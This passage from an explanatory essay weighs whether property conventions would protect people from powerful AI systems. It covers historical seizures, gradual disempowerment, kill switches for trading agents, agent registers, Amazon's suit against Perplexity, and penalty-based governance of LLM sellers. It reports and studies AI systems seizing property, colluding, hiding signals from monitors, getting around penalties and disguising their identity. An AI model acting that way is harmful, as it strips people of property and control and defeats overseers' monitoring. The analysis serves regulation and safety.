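Russia after the 1917 revolution offers some evidence about *L*. The Bolsheviks nationalised industry, seized farm produce and banned private trade. By Assadi's figures, industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%, and Lenin changed course within a few years. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so expropriation does not explain the whole collapse. The Bolsheviks also took property from the people who ran the factories and grew the food. Taking property from owners who produced nothing would do much less harm, unless it frightened producers.

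Colonial conquerors often left some property alone. Assadi notes that members of the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles, and that the rulers of Hyderabad kept their lands throughout British rule in India. He also writes that, according to the *Secret History of the Mongols*, the Mongols planned to kill the people of conquered China and turn the land into pasture until an adviser persuaded them to collect taxes instead. In all three cases the conquered people were useful to their conquerors, as rulers or as taxpayers. The cases therefore support Salib and Goldstein's argument from trade more than Assadi's claim that people would be safe even if they had nothing to offer.

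The removal of the Cherokee from their land in the American south-east is harder to explain away. Assadi blames President Andrew Jackson's racism and the government's failure to keep settlers out. He considers the policy irrational because it taught other tribes not to trust American promises, which made later wars more costly. But it damaged trust only among other tribes. White settlers could see that the policy did not apply to them, so they had little reason to fear for their own farms. Yudkowsky and Soares predict the same pattern for AI systems.

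Even the policy that Assadi considers rational took most of the land. President Thomas Jefferson wanted the tribes to adopt modern farming, which needed perhaps a tenth as much land, and to give up the rest in what Assadi describes as a partly forced sale. AI systems that followed Jefferson's example would not be respecting human property, because they would leave people only enough to live on and take everything else.

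Assadi regards Tasmania as the closest match to what the sceptics fear. By his account, its people had been cut off for about 10,000 years, had lost many technologies and had no government that settlers could negotiate with. Europeans killed many of them in the nineteenth century and moved the survivors to a penal colony, where most died, though some people today descend from Tasmanian women who lived with seal hunters. He argues that people and AI systems will be different because they will have shared a system of property before the gap in ability becomes so wide, so his case depends heavily on events happening in that order.

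Yudkowsky and Soares cite the dodo, which people hunted without considering its rights. Assadi replies, following the researcher Katja Grace, that people don't trade with animals because they can't communicate with them. For example, ants could clean the insides of pipes for a wage if they understood the offer. People understand trade, so AI systems could include them in at least simple trades, much as Amazon coexists with a man who sells ice cream on a beach. However, courts and police that Amazon doesn't control also protect the ice cream seller.

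Filan raised the example of pigs, which people eat even though pigs do not want to die. If fear of setting a precedent were a strong motive, people who expect powerful AI should be giving up meat, but most of those who work on its dangers have not. Assadi answered that animals do not spare one another either, and that few people have yet considered how AI systems might treat them. People's treatment of animals is a weak guide to what AI systems would do, because animals have never shared a legal system with people, but it does show that intelligent beings can ignore a precedent for a long time.

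History also suggests that seizures can spread once they begin. Filan imagined that each AI system had a 0.5% chance of starting one. With 200 systems acting independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one would, and the others would then have less reason to hold back. Assadi thinks AI systems might police one another to prevent this, as the American government should have policed the settlers on Cherokee land.

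### Keeping the title and losing control

People could keep legal title to everything they own and still lose most of what ownership gives them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and states serve people reasonably well largely because they depend on people. Labour receives about 60% of American national income, and consumers do about 70% of the spending. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve as soldiers, and officials and soldiers can refuse orders. If AI systems did most of this work, companies and governments would have less reason to give people what they want.

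A country can become richer while this happens. Suppose nobody steals from a retired couple, and their savings grow by 5% a year after living costs while the economy grows by 20%. After 20 years their savings are 2.7 times as large, but their share of the economy has fallen by 93%. Kulveit and colleagues call this kind of loss of influence relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if people can no longer afford basic goods, for example because AI systems have bid up the price of land and energy. If those prices rose as fast as the economy, the couple could buy only 7% as much land or energy as before.

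The law could also become harder for owners to use. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to draft and interpret more of it, perhaps in forms that suit machines better than people. For instance, a land registry might require owners to answer any challenge to their title within an hour. An owner without a capable AI system could then lose a house, even though the rule formally applied to everyone equally.

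States that live on oil revenue offer a partial precedent. Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments with little need to tax their citizens can more easily ignore them. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, so the effect is not inevitable, but Norway already had strong institutions and still needed its people's work. A commenter on Patel's post doubted that people could keep political power after losing economic power, and cited the European aristocracy as a group that lost both.

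Redistribution would help people pay their bills, but it might not restore their influence. If the government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would rely for money on a state that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as moving the problem from the economy to politics. They also say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

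*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose control. A financial crisis or a political backlash could slow AI before people lost the power to change course, though an interruption would not by itself restore what they had already lost.

Slow erosion also avoids the restraint Assadi relies on. A sudden seizure alarms other owners, but a levy of 2% a year on idle assets might not, even though it would take nearly two-thirds of those assets within 50 years. AI systems that own property would have reason to oppose a tax on every owner, but not a registry that gave owners an hour to respond, since they could easily meet the deadline.

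## Which rules could keep these conventions stable?

Well-designed rules could protect money, property and contracts as more AI agents use them. The main proposals address four problems: agents may all act at once, cheat under names they can discard, spread their losses to people, or break rules that nobody enforces.

### Halting trade when agents all sell

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned central bankers in June 2026 that AI agents could amplify volatility if they reacted similarly to the same triggers. In *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), she raised three possible responses. Regulators could check whether markets can cope with AI agents. Developers could build public policy aims into agents' goals. Circuit breakers or kill switches could limit or stop trading across the market if faulty models caused a meltdown.

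The Bank is still exploring whether it needs any of these, but Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, saw a potential shift because the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were enough. Breeden said those rules did not anticipate autonomous agents and that people could not realistically oversee everything agents do.

A kill switch, unlike a circuit breaker, can turn off particular programs whatever prices are doing. Since 2018, European Union rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once, and Britain kept those rules in its own law when it left the EU. Each firm controls only its own switch, so shutting off the agents in a crash that involved hundreds of firms would take hundreds of separate decisions.

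A switch for the whole market would be faster, but turning off only the AI agents could deepen a crash if they were also the main buyers. Suppose traders want to sell 1,000 shares a minute and buy 900, with agents accounting for 300 of the sales and 600 of the purchases. Without the agents, traders want to sell 700 shares and buy only 300, so the shortfall in demand grows from 100 shares to 400. Halting all trading avoids this problem, but prevents people who need cash from selling.

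A single switch is also a new point of failure, because a false alarm or an attacker could close a healthy market. A safeguard caused similar damage in 2024, when a faulty update from the security software company CrowdStrike disrupted businesses around the world. Breeden mentions that episode when discussing cyberattacks, and asks whether banks need backup arrangements that would let one institution take over another's basic functions. A market-wide switch would need something similar, such as a tested way to reopen trading within minutes.

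### Would traders rush to sell before a halt?

If traders know a halt is coming, they may sell sooner to avoid being stuck with shares they can't sell. Suppose an investor has to make a payment today. Selling a share now costs $2, because the price is temporarily low. Waiting costs nothing if the market stays open, but costs $5 if trading stops and the payment is late. The investor should sell now if the chance of a halt is above 40%. That sale pushes the price closer to the level that triggers the halt, so the next investor may also put the chance above 40%.

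A shorter halt weakens this incentive. If trading stops for only five minutes and the delay costs the investor 50 cents, waiting is better even when a halt is certain. This is a reason to prefer brief pauses, like the five-second one that preceded the recovery in 2010, to a switch that might close a market for the rest of the day.

China tried a longer halt in January 2016. Its rule paused share trading for 15 minutes if the main index fell by 5%, and closed the market for the day if the fall reached 7%. On 7 January the index had fallen by 7% within minutes of trading resuming after the 15-minute pause, and the authorities suspended the rule after four trading days. The rush to sell fits the theory, but investors had other worries, including a weakening currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders.

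AI agents might rush sooner than people did, because they can track the distance to the threshold continuously and act within seconds. Regulators could keep the threshold secret, but uncertainty can also cause confusion, as it did when exchanges cancelled trades in 2010.

The same problem affects Breeden's suggestion about agents' goals. If regulators told every agent to stop selling once a share had fallen by 5%, each would have a reason to sell at 4.9%. Giving all the agents the same instruction could therefore make them act more alike.

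### What the Bank of England knows so far

The Bank of England has evidence about how widely firms use agents, but much less about what the agents would do in a crisis. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports an October survey of financial firms by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, another British regulator. Firms could report more than one level of autonomy.

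| How firms use AI agents | Share of firms that answered the full survey |
|---|---|
| **To support decisions that people control** | 80% |
| **To act within set restrictions** | 46% |
| **To act with conditional autonomy** | 22% |
| **To act with broad autonomy** | 2% |

These figures count firms, so they don't measure how much money the agents control. In November the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors threats to the financial system, judged that firms still made limited use of agents in the most important financial functions. It wanted safeguards to develop as firms gave agents more authority.

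The committee's concerns about runs and crashes are mostly forecasts. It warned that agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments, leaving banks and regulators less time to respond, even if every agent worked as intended. Committee member Jonathan Hall warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Simulations have produced each of these effects, but the Bank has not reported seeing any of them in a live market.

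The committee has firmer evidence that agents are hard to control. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) cites recent incidents involving individual agents and groups of agents, mainly as a sign of growing cyber and operational risk.

Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England of a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. The Bank disagreed, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026), and cited its simulations and scenario analysis. One of the simulations, Project Logos, has LLM agents manage portfolios in a simulated market to find out which design features lead them to herd. The Bank runs it with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks.

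### Requiring agents to differ

EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports that Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned in November 2026 about traders who rely on a few AI models trained on overlapping data. One possible remedy is to limit how much trading can run on any one model.

Such a limit would force some firms to use a model they considered worse, and regulators would have to decide when two models were different enough. The limit might also achieve little. In Kohli's simulation, having more AI providers did not reduce the market's worst falls, but varying the agents' risk rules did.

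Requiring firms to use different risk rules is therefore more promising. If 100 equal-sized firms all sell after a 10% loss, they all sell at once. If regulators spread the triggers evenly between 5% and 25%, only about five firms sell for each further percentage point of loss. Firms with a 5% trigger will often sell just before prices recover, while those with a 25% trigger may suffer large losses. A regulator would have to justify treating firms differently, or let them choose their own triggers and risk that most would choose the same round number.

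### Tracing an agent to its principal

Rules about trading cannot stop an agent from cheating a customer and reappearing under a new name. Hadfield and Koh discuss identifying and registering agents so that anyone an agent harms can find a person or company to hold responsible. Companies already have to register before they can do business under their own name.

An identity system for agents would have to establish the three things that Business Quarter lists: which system started a transaction, whom it represented, and what authority it had. The principal could sign a digital statement that names the agent, lists what it may buy, and sets a spending limit and an expiry date. The agent would attach the statement to each order, and the seller would check the signature before accepting. Replacing the agent would not erase a bad record, because the same principal would have to sign for the new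 agent.

Liability deters cheating more when victims can identify the principal behind an agent. Suppose an agent can gain $1,000 by cheating. If victims trace its principal and win compensation only 10% of the time, the penalty has to exceed $10,000 to make cheating unprofitable. If identification raises that chance to 80%, a penalty of just over $1,250 is enough. Compensation equal to the victim's $1,000 loss would still be too low, so courts would need to add a fine.

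Neither penalty deters a shell company with $200 in the bank. Regulators could require a deposit or insurance before an agent may trade, though this would burden small businesses most. AI systems with property rights could post the deposit themselves.

A register would create risks. If every seller had to consult it and it went offline, agents could not buy anything. Anyone who stole a principal's signature could spend in that person's name, and the register's operator could learn what people buy. Separate registers would limit the damage from a failure, but sellers would have to decide which ones to trust.

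Securities markets already have a narrow version of this system. European trading rules require firms to record a code for the algorithm behind each investment decision, so that regulators can trace a bad trade. No comparable rule covers an agent that orders groceries. *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure*, a post by Munday on the Bank of England's staff blog, describes the responsibility as shared between developers, regulators and those who run payment systems. The British government plans to consult on how payment rules should apply to agents.

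### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

An American lawsuit has tested whether a shop can keep out its customers' agents. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, with an agent that can shop for the user. Amazon sued in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity had disguised the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity argued that an agent working for a customer should have the same access as the customer.

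In March 2026 a court temporarily barred Perplexity's AI shopping agent from Amazon's site, according to PYMNTS's *Appeals Court Overturns Ban on Perplexity AI Shopping Agents on Amazon* (2026). The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban on 4 August. Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot* reports that the judges thought Amazon was unlikely to win its claim that the agent's access to its servers broke computer-hacking laws. The court reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site through the agent, according to Rijo (2026) in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*.

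The judges also thought that a ban would "impair consumer choice" and hold back a new technology, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place on 10 September. The agent could therefore keep shopping on Amazon, though Begeek's *Perplexity force Amazon à accepter une nouvelle réalité du web* (2026) notes that lifting the ban did not end the underlying suit.

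The court's reasoning resembles the contract rules that attribute a program's actions to the person who uses it. If the user is the one visiting the shop, it is natural to treat the user as placing the order too. But the ruling does not decide who should pay if Perplexity's software buys the wrong thing, or whether a shop could forbid agents in its terms of sale. Rijo's conclusion that no statute now lets retailers bar agents goes further than this preliminary ruling on a hacking claim.

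Even if shops have to admit AI agents, they have good reasons to want the agents to identify themselves. A shop that limits a scarce toy to two per customer needs to know if one person has sent 50 agents. But identification would also let shops show agents worse offers or charge them more, which would weaken one of the few checks on high prices. A rule that required agents to identify themselves could therefore also forbid shops from discriminating against them.

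### How closely should agent markets connect with ours?

Even agents with known and solvent principals can suffer losses that spread to other people. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomasev and colleagues use the term "sandbox economies" for markets in which agents trade with one another. These markets can be more or less permeable, meaning open to the human economy. Tomasev and colleagues expect current trends to produce a vast, highly permeable agent economy that nobody planned, and they argue for designing agents' markets deliberately instead.

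Suppose agents trade computing time for tokens that nobody can exchange for dollars. If the tokens become worthless, the agents have to find another way to trade, but no person loses savings. But if pension funds hold the tokens and banks accept them as security for loans, the same crash also hurts people who have never used an agent.

The harm can grow faster than the connection. Let *L* be the initial loss in the agents' market, *k* the share of each loss there that passes to people, and *m* the share of people's losses that passes back, for example because they sell tokens to raise cash. As losses go back and forth, people lose

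*kL* + *k*(*km*)*L* + *k*(*km*)²*L* + … = *kL*/(1 − *km*).

If *L* is $100 million and *m* is one half, people lose about $22 million when *k* is 20% and about $133 million when *k* is 80%. Making the connection four times as strong therefore makes their losses six times as large.

The value of *k* depends on whether exchanges convert the tokens, banks lend against them, shops admit agents and principals let agents spend freely, so no single actor sets it. Each exchange earns fees by converting tokens, while most of the harm from a crash falls on others, so it has little reason to refuse alone. Amazon tried to limit agents' access to one shop, but an appeals court temporarily blocked the attempt. Some banks have restricted outside agents' access to customers' accounts, but those limits don't bind other banks. Customers who expected a bank to impose such limits during a run might also withdraw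 earlier.

Separation also makes agents much less useful, because an agent that cannot spend dollars cannot book a holiday or find a cheaper loan. Breeden worries that incompatible systems will confine agents to "walled gardens", and the Bank is helping to design British payment infrastructure that agents can use. A more practical aim may be to leave everyday purchases open while limiting the connections that could spread large losses in a crisis, such as bank loans secured on agents' tokens.

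### Published rules with penalties

Agents that trade among themselves may have no court or disapproving neighbour to restrain them. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) argues that training and written instructions cannot guarantee good conduct, so the surrounding system should give agents incentives to behave well. It proposes a governance graph, a formal set of rules that defines who may act, what monitors can observe, which actions are penalised, and how to record and review the evidence. For example, an agent that breaks a pricing rule might move from good standing to a warning, then a fine, then suspension, with set steps for regaining good standing.

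The companion paper tested this on LLM sellers that chose how much to produce, which let them raise prices by restricting supply. Without rules, severe collusion occurred in 50% of 90 runs. With a published governance graph and automatic penalties, it occurred in 5.6%. A written ban without penalties did not reliably reduce collusion. But in Keppo and colleagues' experiment, an instruction to avoid collusion was enough to bring prices down, so the effect of an instruction without penalties seems to depend on the model and the market.

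The penalties worked in a market that the researchers built and could fully observe. Pierucci and colleagues warn that real agents might hide signals to one another in prices, timing or product descriptions. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, add that agents might find ways around penalties. They add that a turn-taking rule that works for a few agents could fail when many flood the channel with messages. Publishing offences could also teach other agents how to commit them, as the records of rejected cheats did in Vaid's experiments. Agents with normative competence would need fewer formal penalties, but nobody has shown that agents can reliably police one another.

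### Could strict rules drive agents away?

Monitors that make mistakes also penalize honest agents. In the lamp market, two sellers each gain $200 a week by colluding. Suppose a monitor detects collusion in 60% of the weeks when it occurs, and wrongly accuses an honest seller in 5% of weeks. Each week, a colluding seller would expect to pay 60% of the fine on average, and an honest seller 5%. Colluding stops being worthwhile when the difference, 55% of the fine, exceeds $200, so the fine has to be at least $364.

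An honest seller then loses about $18 a week to mistaken fines and must charge 36 cents more for each of 50 lamps to recover it. Customers are still much better off than if collusion added $4. But a rival site without rules can offer lamps for $4.00 instead of $4.36, at least until its sellers start to collude. This gives honest sellers and their customers a reason to move there. Doubling the fine would double the extra charge to 73 cents. If the monitor wrongly accused sellers in only 1% of weeks, a smaller fine would be enough and the extra charge would fall to about 7 cents. Accurate monitoring is therefore a better way than harsh penalties to keep agents in a regulated market.

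Regulated markets also offer things that agents and their principals want, such as a way to reverse mistaken trades and courts that enforce contracts. Principals still need ordinary money, so regulators can supervise the firms that convert agents' earnings into it. Neither protection is complete, because agents can trade for a long time before anyone converts the proceeds, and the firm that converts them may be in another country.

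### Rules in force and rules under discussion

As of December 2026, most of the binding rules that apply to AI agents are older ones covering all trading programs or anyone who uses software to make a contract. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, has drawn up 12 non-binding practices for adopting AI responsibly. They cover management oversight, testing and incident handling.

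| Problem | In force in December 2026 | Proposed or under study |
|---|---|---|
| **Agents act at once** | Trading pauses and price bands; emergency order cancellation by each trading firm in the EU and Britain | Market-wide limits or kill switches for AI trading; varied models or risk rules |
| **Agents discard their names** | Contract law that binds whoever uses the software; codes for trading algorithms in the EU and Britain | A general register of agents; required deposits or insurance; British rules on payments by agents |
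| **Losses spread to people** | Restrictions that individual banks have chosen to impose | Deliberate limits on how closely agents' markets connect with the human economy |
| **Nobody enforces rules among agents** | The terms of individual platforms, and ordinary law against their principals | Governance graphs with automatic penalties |
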